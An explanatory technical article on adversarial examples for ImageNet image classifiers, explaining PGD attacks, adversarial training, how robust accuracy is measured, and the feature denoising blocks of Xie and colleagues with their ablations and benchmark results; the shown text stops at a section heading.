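# Architectural defences against adversarial examples and how they are tested on ImageNet

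## Adversarial examples, attacks and the ImageNet task

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network correctly labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

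Researchers have proposed many defences, some of which change how the network learns, while others clean up the image before the network receives it. An architectural defence changes the network's layers or the operations inside them, in the hope of making the network harder to fool. Researchers test such a change by attacking the finished network and counting its mistakes. For large, realistic photographs, they usually use ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled images.

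### What the attacker may do

A classifier computes one score for each class it knows and returns the class with the highest score. Write x for an image, as a long list of colour values between 0 and 255, y for its correct class, and δ (delta) for the change an attacker adds. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if the network's top class for x + δ is not y, while x + δ is still a valid image and

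max over i of |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that any single pixel value may change. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) explain that the common budget of 4/255 lets each value move up or down independently by at most 4 units on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker can therefore alter every pixel, but only slightly. Some papers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 instead, so a budget of 0.031 in those papers is about 8/255.

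The budget is one part of a threat model, which states the limits on an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say a threat model should specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without these, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because any successful attack might fall outside what the defender had in mind. They concede that the small-change rule poorly matches real attackers, who can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. But they argue for keeping it because it is precise, and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

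A white-box attacker has access to the whole network, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has to work from the network's outputs or from a substitute model. A substitute is often enough, since adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because, as in cryptography, a defender should assume that the design will leak. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

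An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one class chosen in advance. The difference matters on ImageNet because many of its categories are nearly identical. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that making a network mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman is not very impressive, so they gave each image a random target class. Random targets make the attack harder, so the same network can have a far higher robust accuracy under them than under an untargeted attack, and the two figures should not be ranked together.

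### One step of projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks use the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss.

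The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L the loss, θ the weights and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

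With ε = 4 and α = 1, a colour value that is 120 in the clean image may range from 116 to 124. PGD usually starts from a random point inside this budget, which might put the value at 123.6. The attacker runs the image forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward to get the gradient. If the gradient entry for this value is +0.0003, the value rises by a full unit to 124.6, because only the sign of the entry matters, and the projection cuts it back to 124. A neighbouring value that is 57 in the clean image and now at 55 might have a negative entry. It drops to 54, which is within its range of 53 to 61, so it needs no projection. Every other value in the image moves in the same step. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the changed image and repeats the process.

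A targeted attack computes the loss with the target class in place of y and steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image. It needs only one gradient computation, but it relies on that gradient to predict the loss all the way to the edge of the perturbation budget, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

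### Adversarial training and its price

The same attack supplies the most durable defence so far. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E( max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ).

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for each image, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it minimises the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the data (the E). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a fixed number of PGD steps approximates the maximum.

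Each of those steps needs its own forward and backward pass, because changing the pixels changes the gradient. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training, because it needs K passes to build the example and one to update the weights. Their timings on a small dataset come close to this. Normal training took 780 minutes and training with seven steps took 5,418.

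Training on multi-step adversarial examples is difficult on ImageNet because it requires so much computation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports no benefit from it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) succeeded in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, using 30 steps of size 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. On 128 GPUs, training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network and 52 hours for a 152-layer one. Shafahi and colleagues needed much less computation. They compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, and show the network each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. They trained a robust ImageNet model in two days on four GPUs.

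Simply taking fewer steps is riskier. Qin and colleagues trained networks on a small dataset with one or two PGD steps and found that the loss around each image became very uneven, whereas with four or more steps it stayed nearly linear. An uneven loss makes gradients a poor guide for an attacker, so a network can resist weak attacks but fail against strong ones. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can still find them another way, for instance with a substitute network or a different loss.

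### Reading a robust accuracy figure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack. True robustness is the share of images for which no allowed change produces an error. An attack searches only some of those changes, so an image that survives it may still have an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness.

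Suppose one attack fools a network on 400 of 1,000 images, including those the network misclassifies without any attack. Robust accuracy is then 60%. A second attack fools it on only 350 images, but 50 of these are images on which the first attack failed. Testing with the second attack alone would give 65%, while counting every image on which either attack succeeds gives 450 failures and a robust accuracy of 55%. Further attacks can lower this figure but never raise it, because an image counts as a failure once any attack succeeds on it. A lower bound on true robustness requires a mathematical proof, and certified accuracy provides such a bound.

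Accuracy measured under an attack can be much higher than a network's true robust accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples and then tested it with a one-step attack at a budget of 4/255. It kept 74.0% accuracy, not far below its clean accuracy of about 77%. Under the multi-step version of the same attack, its accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for an undefended network, so nearly all of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the one-step test.

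Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around single images, found very similar losses each time, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, but it has not held up well as a general rule. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published models with stronger attacks, including improved forms of PGD. They obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Results can also depend on how an attack is implemented, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents a benchmark for finding which implementations come closest to a model's worst case.

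Robust accuracy also carries ordinary sampling error, since researchers often test on a subset of images to save time. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.6 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 3 points either way. On 50,000 images the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. A code example from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, runs PGD on only 50 images and prints a robust accuracy of 58.0%, for which the standard error is 7 points. That sample is large enough for a demonstration but too small to rank two defences. Two networks tested on the same images share some of this error, so the difference between their accuracies usually varies less than the formula suggests. Testing on more images does not compensate for an attack that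 is too weak.

### ImageNet beside CIFAR-10

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest, begun in 2010, that made ImageNet a standard test of image recognition. The version in common use has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class according to ImageNet's site. The organisers have never released the labels for the 100,000 test images, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so researchers report results on the 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. The photographs vary in size, and researchers usually shrink each one and cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre.

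Researchers first test many defences on CIFAR-10, which is much smaller than ImageNet. It has ten classes of object, such as frogs and trucks, in 32 by 32 pixel images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). An ImageNet input has 49 times as many colour values, and every pass through the network takes correspondingly more computation. Results on CIFAR-10 may not hold on ImageNet.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the scores of all the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, and the averages show roughly how well these models do on each task. The robust scores are measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

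| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Training images | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |
| Images used for testing | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual input size | 224 by 224 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
| Colour values per image | 150,528 | 3,072 |
| Usual budget | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Robust models in Bunzel's count | 30 | 98 |
| Their mean clean accuracy | 73.12% | 87.49% |
| Their mean robust accuracy | 46.69% | 53.44% |

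The ImageNet perturbation budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, yet the average robust accuracy is still lower. Bunzel also compared each ImageNet model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or the closest standard architecture, and the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) still selects its ImageNet models by their AutoAttack scores at a budget of 4/255.

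### Where architecture ends and other defences begin

Input preprocessing compresses the image, blurs it or adds noise, without changing the classifier. Training methods keep the same layers but change how the weights are learned. Architectural defences change the computation between input and output. Feature denoising, for example, smooths the network's intermediate results instead of the pixels.

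The distinction between architectural defences and preprocessing is partly one of labelling. Athalye and colleagues write a preprocessed classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the cleaning step and f is the original network. A white-box attacker can treat the two as a single network with g as its first layer. In practice, the difference is in the training. A preprocessor often sits in front of a classifier trained without it, whereas Xie and colleagues train their denoising blocks jointly with all the other layers, so that the rest of the network can adapt to them. Published classifications also disagree. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) counts a defence that randomises network layers as preprocessing.

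Changes to the architecture are harder to separate from changes to training. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) puts both under one heading, "model modification". *SAGE* (2025) classes defensive distillation as network design, although the method trains a network on the softened outputs of another and need not change any layers. Some methods change both architecture and training. Qin and colleagues propose a new training objective that requires a smooth loss, so they also replace the network's usual activation function (the simple non-linear operation applied after each layer) with a smoother one.

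Most architectural defences are combined with adversarial training, as *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) observes, so it is unclear from a high robust accuracy alone whether the architecture or the training is responsible. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so a new block might help only because it makes the network bigger. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing a defence's components one at a time and attacking what is left. For an architectural defence, that means training a second network of about the same size without the component, on the same data and against the same attack.

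## The feature denoising block

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps from the input image. A feature map is a grid of numbers, called activations, with one for each position in the image. A large activation suggests that a pattern the network has learned, such as an edge or a texture, is present at that position. Each map is a channel, so a layer with 256 channels describes every position with 256 numbers. Xie and colleagues based their defence on a difference they saw between the feature maps of clean and adversarial images.

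### Noise in the feature maps

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on clean images and looked at single channels from the middle of the network. After a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, the network labelled a photograph of a digital clock as a space heater. The strong activations lay mostly on meaningful content in the clean image, but in the adversarial image they also appeared across irrelevant regions. Other images showed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that the threat model limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the features, and that the perturbation grows from layer to layer until the false activations overwhelm the true ones.

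The growth itself was already known. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured it at each layer l as

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

where f_l(x) stands for the layer's activations on the clean image x, x′ is the perturbed image, and ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. They averaged this over 30 images. When they put a denoiser in front of the classifier, it removed much of the pixel perturbation, but the remainder grew on its way through the network and ended up almost as large as with no denoiser. Random noise ended up much smaller. Accuracy followed the features rather than the pixels. In a larger test at 16/255, the denoiser brought images about 60% closer to their clean originals, yet the classifier scored 13.8%, against 14.4% without it. The attacks did not even take the denoiser into account.

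A more recent measurement also suggests the growth depends on how the attacker made the perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. In the first layer of a ResNet-18, clean images activated about 36 items on average and PGD images about 40. By the last stage, the averages were 126 for clean images, 351 for PGD images and 128 for images from the one-step FGSM attack.

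Xie and colleagues concede that they could show the noise but not measure it well across models. Adding a block and retraining the network tends to change the size and distribution of all its features, so two networks have no common scale for comparison. Later work has not fully solved this. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) proposes a layer-by-layer measure and finds that clean and adversarial images diverge before the final convolutional layer. But it uses a single trained model per architecture, and an attempt to reproduce one model's results by retraining failed. The only direct evidence Xie and colleagues give that their blocks remove noise is a set of feature maps in which much of the stray activation disappears after the denoising step, so the main evidence for the blocks is accuracy under attack.

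### From input to output

Liao and colleagues kept their denoiser in front of the classifier, but trained it to restore the classifier's high-level outputs instead of the pixels. Xie and colleagues moved the denoising inside the network. Their block takes the features x from any layer and returns features z of the same shape, in three steps:

- A denoising operation replaces the features at each position with a kind of average over several positions. The result is y.
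- A 1×1 convolution multiplies the features at each position by a matrix W of learned weights. It mixes channels but does not mix positions.
- The block adds the result to its original input.

For position i, the whole block computes

zᵢ = xᵢ + W yᵢ.

The addition is a residual connection, also called a skip connection because the input skips the other two steps. Only the denoising operation smooths the features. Training sets W, which determines how much the smoothed features contribute to the output.

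The design comes from *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017), in which Wang, Girshick and colleagues built a similar block mainly for classifying video. They pointed out that if W starts at zero, the block initially returns its input unchanged, so it can be added to a trained network without disturbing it. The released code for feature denoising does something similar, according to a copy in the repository *Feature Space Attack* (2020), where the 1×1 convolution is followed by a normalisation step whose scale starts at zero. Each block therefore returns its input unchanged at first, and smoothing begins only as training raises the scale.

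### The denoising operations

The version that worked best uses non-local means, a method for cleaning up photographs that Buades, Coll and Morel published in 2005. A photograph often contains many similar patches, such as parts of the same wall. Averaging similar patches cancels some of the noise without blending the wall into whatever stands in front of it. Applied to features, the method computes

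yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ,

where j runs over every position in the feature map, f gives a weight based on how similar positions i and j are, and C(x) is a normalising factor.

Xie and colleagues tried two kinds of weight. The Gaussian version uses

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) / √d ), with C(x) = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions that embed the features before they are compared, and d is the number of channels. In the released code, the embeddings have half as many channels as the features, and d is the number of embedding channels. Dividing by C makes the weights at each position a softmax, so they add up to 1.

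The dot-product version uses

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ, with C(x) = N,

where N is the number of positions. These weights do not generally add up to 1. Xie and colleagues found that this version works without embeddings, whereas the Gaussian version needs them, so the dot-product operation adds no learned weights of its own. Rearranging the sum shows what it does:

yᵢ = M xᵢ, where M = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ xⱼᵀ.

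M is a square matrix that records how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the image. Multiplying by M strengthens combinations of channels that occur at many positions relative to those that occur at only a few.

The bilateral filter uses the same weighted average as non-local means, but only over a small neighbourhood Ω(i), such as the 3×3 square around position i:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) Σ_{j∈Ω(i)} f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ.

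The mean filter drops the similarity weights and takes a plain average of the neighbourhood:

yᵢ = (1 / |Ω(i)|) Σ_{j∈Ω(i)} xⱼ.

It reduces noise but also blurs real structure. The median filter, which Xie and colleagues describe as rare in deep networks, takes the middle value in each channel separately:

yᵢ = median{ xⱼ : j ∈ Ω(i) }.

A few extreme values have little effect on a median, however extreme they are, so a median filter is well suited to removing isolated spikes. All of these operations improved robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training. Even the mean filter helped, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

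The Gaussian version is closely related to self-attention, the central operation in transformer networks. Self-attention updates each word in a sentence, or each patch of an image, with an average over all the others, weighted by a softmax of dot products between embeddings. Wang and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their non-local operation. Xie and colleagues' denoising block differs by averaging each xⱼ itself, rather than a further learned embedding of it, so every channel in y still corresponds to the same channel in x.

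### A worked example

Suppose a feature map has two channels and eight positions. The first channel responds to the object and the second to the background. Two positions lie on the object and have features (3, 0), and five lie on the background and have (0, 3). The last position is also on the background, but the attacker has raised its first channel from 0 to 1, so its features are (1, 3).

To denoise the perturbed position, the Gaussian version of the block takes that position's dot product with every position, divides each result by √2 because there are two channels, and exponentiates it. For simplicity, this example omits the embedding that the real block needs.

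| Compared with | Positions | Dot product with (1, 3) | f | Share of total weight, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | e^(3/√2) ≈ 8.34 | 0.002 |
| Clean background (0, 3) | 5 | 9 | e^(9/√2) ≈ 580.5 | 0.142 |
| Itself (1, 3) | 1 | 10 | e^(10/√2) ≈ 1,177.4 | 0.287 |

The weights add up to 2 × 8.34 + 5 × 580.5 + 1,177.4 ≈ 4,097. The new value in the first channel is

(2 × 8.34 × 3 + 5 × 580.5 × 0 + 1,177.4 × 1) / 4,097 ≈ 0.30.

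A plain average over all eight positions gives

(3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 8 = 0.875.

The plain average barely lowers the false activation, because the average includes the object's activations. It also gives 0.875 at the two object positions, where the correct value is 3, so the object and the background become indistinguishable. Softmax weights keep the object positions at about 2.97 and reduce the false activation from a third of the object's strength to about a tenth.

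Most of the remaining 0.30 comes from the perturbed position's weight on itself. Real feature maps have many more positions, and with 50 clean background positions instead of five, the value would fall to about 0.04. The smoothing also spreads a little of the error, raising each clean background position from 0 to about 0.17.

Dot-product weights give (3.5, 20.6) at the perturbed position. The first channel has gone up because the weights add up to about 7.6 instead of 1, but its ratio to the second channel has fallen from a third to about a sixth. Later layers can adjust the overall scale, so this ratio matters more than the size.

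The denoising depends on the noise differing between similar positions. If the attacker pushed all six background positions to (1, 3), they would be identical, and the softmax average would return a first channel of about 1.00, with no denoising. A white-box attacker can look for such perturbations because the gradient passes through the block. To counter this, Xie and colleagues rely on joint adversarial training, which adapts the weights to noise designed to get past the smoothing.

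### Where the blocks go

A ResNet-152 consists mainly of 50 residual blocks, ordinary groups of layers that each have their own skip connection. They form four groups, named res2 to res5. Each group after res2 halves the height and width of the feature maps and doubles the number of channels. Xie and colleagues add one denoising block after the last residual block of each group. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the four blocks work on feature maps of these sizes:

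| Group | Residual blocks | Feature map | Channels | Pairs of positions to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 9,834,496 |
| res3 | 8 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 614,656 |
| res4 | 36 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 38,416 |
| res5 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 2,401 |

A perturbation grows as it passes through the network, so later layers would amplify whatever a single early block missed. Four blocks smooth the features at different depths, and joint training lets the later blocks adjust to changes in the earlier ones.

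Comparing every pair of positions takes a lot of computation on large feature maps, and nearly all the comparisons are in the first block. The dot-product version can avoid most of this computation by computing M first, which has only 256 × 256 entries at res2. The released code does this when M is smaller than the table of pairwise comparisons. Xie and colleagues also built a denser network with a denoising block after every residual block. To make training feasible, they used 2×2 pooling to shrink the set of positions being averaged, which cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter.

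### Why smoothing alone is not enough

A denoising operation can't distinguish false activations from real ones, so it can suppress both. In the worked example, the softmax average would still have reduced the 1 in the first channel if it had been a faint but real sign of a small object. A median over all eight positions would set the first channel to 0 everywhere, which removes the false 1 but also both of the object's 3s. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), in its account of later designs, describes an argument by Kim and colleagues that even features an attacker can exploit may be useful for classification.

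Repeated smoothing in transformers can make features too similar. *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (2023) treats self-attention as a form of non-local denoising and uses this to explain over-smoothing, which limits what the network can represent. *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting* (2025) measured a standard model on 1,000 images and found that the features of different patches became more alike with each layer.

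The skip connection carries the original features past the smoothing, which preserves both the signal and the noise. If W copied y unchanged, the block's output in the example would be about (1.30, 5.99) at the perturbed position and (5.97, 0.03) on the object. The false activation would then be about 22% as strong as the object's, compared with 33% before the block and 10% in the smoothed features alone. W can learn a better mixture than a plain copy and weight some channels more heavily than others.

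Xie and colleagues tested both parts by removing them from an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with four Gaussian non-local blocks. They used targeted PGD attacks with a maximum perturbation of 16/255.

| Version of the block | Robust accuracy, 10 steps | Robust accuracy, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| Without the residual connection | training failed | training failed |

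Without the 1×1 convolution, the network lost 8.7 points of accuracy under the 100-step attack. Under the 10-step attack, it did no better than the same ResNet-152 with no denoising blocks, which scored 52.5%. Without the residual connection, the training loss did not decrease. Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising is not enough by itself and that the block has to combine the smoothed features with the originals.

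The numbers support that conclusion, but the way the block starts training may explain part of the result. In the released code, the normalisation whose scale starts at zero belongs to the 1×1 convolution. Without the convolution and its normalisation, the block would add the smoothed features at full strength from the first training step instead of starting by passing its input through unchanged. If only the residual connection were removed and the scale still started at zero, the first denoising block would output zeros for every image. The layers after it would have nothing to learn from, and training would fail whether or not smoothing destroys useful signal. A version without the residual connection but with an ordinary starting scale would test smoothing more fairly.

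### Training on clean images only

To test whether the blocks improve image classifiers in general, not only under attack, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 and several variants on clean images alone and measured their accuracy on clean images. They trained the plain network three times to see how much its accuracy varies between runs.

| Network, trained on clean images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
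| ResNet-152 | 78.91% |
| Same network, second run | +0.05 |
| Same network, third run | −0.04 |
| With 4 extra standard residual blocks | +0.13 |
| With 4 blocks containing only the 1×1 convolution and skip connection | +0.15 |
| With 4 mean-filter blocks | +0.01 |
| With 4 median-filter blocks | −0.12 |
| With 4 bilateral blocks (Gaussian) | +0.15 |
| With 4 non-local blocks (Gaussian) | +0.17 |

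The non-local blocks raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.17 points, almost the same gain as from blocks with no denoising operation. Xie and colleagues consider none of the differences significant. Non-local blocks raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points in a smaller ResNet-50, so the larger network may have shown no significant gain partly because it had little left to gain from any extra component. The comparison used only unaltered images, so it did not test whether the blocks would offer any protection without adversarial training.

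With adversarial training, the plain ResNet-152 scored 62.32% on clean images and the version with non-local blocks scored 65.30%, a gain of about 3 points. Xie and colleagues argue that the blocks have a special advantage where robustness matters, because they reduce noise that appears only with adversarial images. That fits the absence of a gain in ordinary training, but it does not fully explain the 3 points, since clean images contain no adversarial noise to remove. The blocks may help the network resist perturbations, which leaves the other layers freer to learn the classes. Alternatively, because adversarial training demands more capacity than ordinary training, even a 152-layer network may have too little, so added components help as they did in the ResNet-50.

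## What attacks showed about feature denoising

Xie and colleagues attacked a 152-layer network with and without their denoising blocks. With the blocks, the network classified about 3 percentage points more of the attacked images correctly. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later attacked the same two networks, aiming for any wrong class instead of a chosen one. Both networks misclassified more than 90% of the images, and the difference between them was too small to measure reliably.

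### The original white-box tests

Xie and colleagues trained their networks only on adversarial images, generated with 30-step PGD and a perturbation limit of 16/255. PGD started from a random point within that limit in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Training ran for 110 epochs with a batch size of 4,096.

The white-box tests used the same kind of attack, with a random target class for each of the 50,000 validation images and between 10 and 2,000 steps of PGD. Any wrong label counted as a failure, even if it was not the attacker's target. After 10 steps, the network with four Gaussian non-local blocks scored 55.7% and the same network without them scored 52.5%. After 2,000 steps, the scores were 42.6% and 39.2%.

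With 50,000 images, the standard error of each score is about 0.2 points, so the choice of images can't explain gaps of 3.2 and 3.4 points. Variation between training runs might explain part of the gaps, since Xie and colleagues measured it only for training on clean images.

Beyond about 1,000 steps, extra steps helped the attacker little. Xie and colleagues also tried FGSM, its multi-step version and a version with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. PGD was stronger than all three. These results are good evidence that the blocks helped against an attacker with a random target, but they don't show how the network does against an attacker with a different goal.

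Part of the gain under attack may come from the blocks' 3-point gain on clean images, since a network that recognises more clean images may also recognise more attacked ones, even if it is no better at resisting the attack. Without blocks, accuracy after 2,000 attack steps was 62.9% of clean accuracy. If the network with blocks had kept the same proportion, it would have scored about 41.1%. By this rough calculation, 1.9 of the 3.4 points come from better classification and 1.5 from better resistance to the attack. Under the 10-step attack, about 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from better classification.

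### How much of the rise came from training

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported the best earlier result on this test, 27.9%. Its method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network's class scores differ between a clean image and its adversarial version. Xie and colleagues doubled that figure, but their networks without denoising blocks had already achieved most of the gain.

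| Network and training | Accuracy, 10-step attack | Rise over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, logit pairing | 27.9% | |
| ResNet-101, Xie and colleagues' training | 49.7% | 21.8 points |
| ResNet-152, same training | 52.5% | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, same training | 55.7% | 3.2 points |

The blocks account for 3.2 of the 27.8 points, or about 12%. Going from 101 layers to 152 contributed almost as much. The 21.8 points in the second row combine a different network with a different training procedure, so they do not measure the effect of training alone. But training clearly matters a great deal, because Kannan and colleagues reached only 3.9% with adversarial training when they left out their penalty. They trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, in batches of 1,600, whereas Xie and colleagues used only adversarial images and much larger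 batches. Neither group tested which of these differences mattered most.

The earlier record was also less solid than it looked, because Kannan and colleagues had tested with attacks of at most 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the models that Kannan's group had released. The attack produced its chosen class on 98.6% of images, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Plots of the loss around test images were sometimes bumpy, with a dip near the original image, and PGD needed more steps to succeed.

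Kannan's group accepted the result for the released models but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) list the 27.9% and the 0.6% side by side, and describe the logit-pairing model they tested themselves as working on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The two figures may therefore belong to quite different networks. Still, the episode explains why Xie and colleagues ran attacks of up to 2,000 steps. Their networks lost about 13 points between 10 and 2,000 steps, with or without denoising blocks, so adversarial training gave both kinds robustness that did not vanish under a longer attack.

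### The null-block control

To check whether the extra weights alone explain the gain, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a network with four "null" blocks. Each null block leaves out the denoising operation but has exactly as many weights as a block with a mean filter, a median filter or dot-product non-local means. Xie and colleagues also trained a network with four extra standard residual blocks.

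Under random-target PGD attacks of up to 100 steps, every kind of denoising block gave higher accuracy than null blocks, standard blocks or no added blocks. The Gaussian non-local version was the most accurate, marginally ahead of the dot-product version. Xie and colleagues conclude that extra weights are not the main reason for the improvement, and the comparison supports that conclusion.

The controls are less complete for the non-local blocks than for the mean and median filters. A null block treats each position separately, while a non-local block lets every position use information from the whole image, which could improve classification even if no noise were removed. A block that combined distant positions without averaging similar ones would separate these two effects, but Xie and colleagues did not include one. For the mean and median filters, the standard residual blocks are a partial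 control because they also combine neighbouring positions, and the filters still outperformed them.

### Black-box tests and the 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues also tested their networks against attackers who had no access to the networks. They used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, whose code was public, and set the budget to 32/255, twice the 16/255 used in training. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five adversarial versions correctly.

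| Network | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Winning defence of the 2017 competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four mean, median or bilateral blocks | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With a Gaussian non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

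The 2017 winner, which cleaned up the pixels before classification, failed mainly against two of the five attacks. It scored 13.4% against the other three. Adversarial training again accounted for most of the improvement, since the adversarially trained network reached 43.1% without denoising blocks. Adding non-local blocks raised that by about 3 points, compared with 1 point for null blocks.

The local filters did no better than the null blocks here, although they had done better in the white-box test. Xie and colleagues infer that, against these attacks, comparing distant parts of the image matters more than local smoothing. The densest network gained 6.4 points over the plain one, but part of that gain may come from the extra weights in its roughly 50 added blocks. There was no null version of that size for comparison.

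The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) of 2018 used the same all-or-nothing rule on a secret set of ImageNet-like images, again with a perturbation limit of 32/255. Each defence had to withstand 48 attacks entered by other contestants. Xie and colleagues won with 50.6%, against 40.8% for the runner-up. All other teams' entries scored below 10%, many of them below 1%.

The winning entry used a different network, ResNeXt-101, with a non-local block after every residual block. The competition included no version of this network without the non-local blocks, so the win can't be credited to feature denoising alone. The ranking also doesn't carry over to white-box attacks. Under random-target PGD at 16/255, the winning network scored 56.0% after 10 steps and 40.4% after 100, while the ResNet-152 with four blocks scored 55.7% and 45.5%. Xie and colleagues had trained the two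 networks with slightly different settings.

An attacker who can send many images to a network and read its answers can also estimate the gradient from those answers. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tried such attacks on eight ImageNet models, including the feature denoising network. Two defences that randomise the input scored higher than all the others in most cases. The researchers' explanation is that random predictions make the estimated gradients unreliable, which hinders this type of attacker in particular.

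### Why a random target is an easy test

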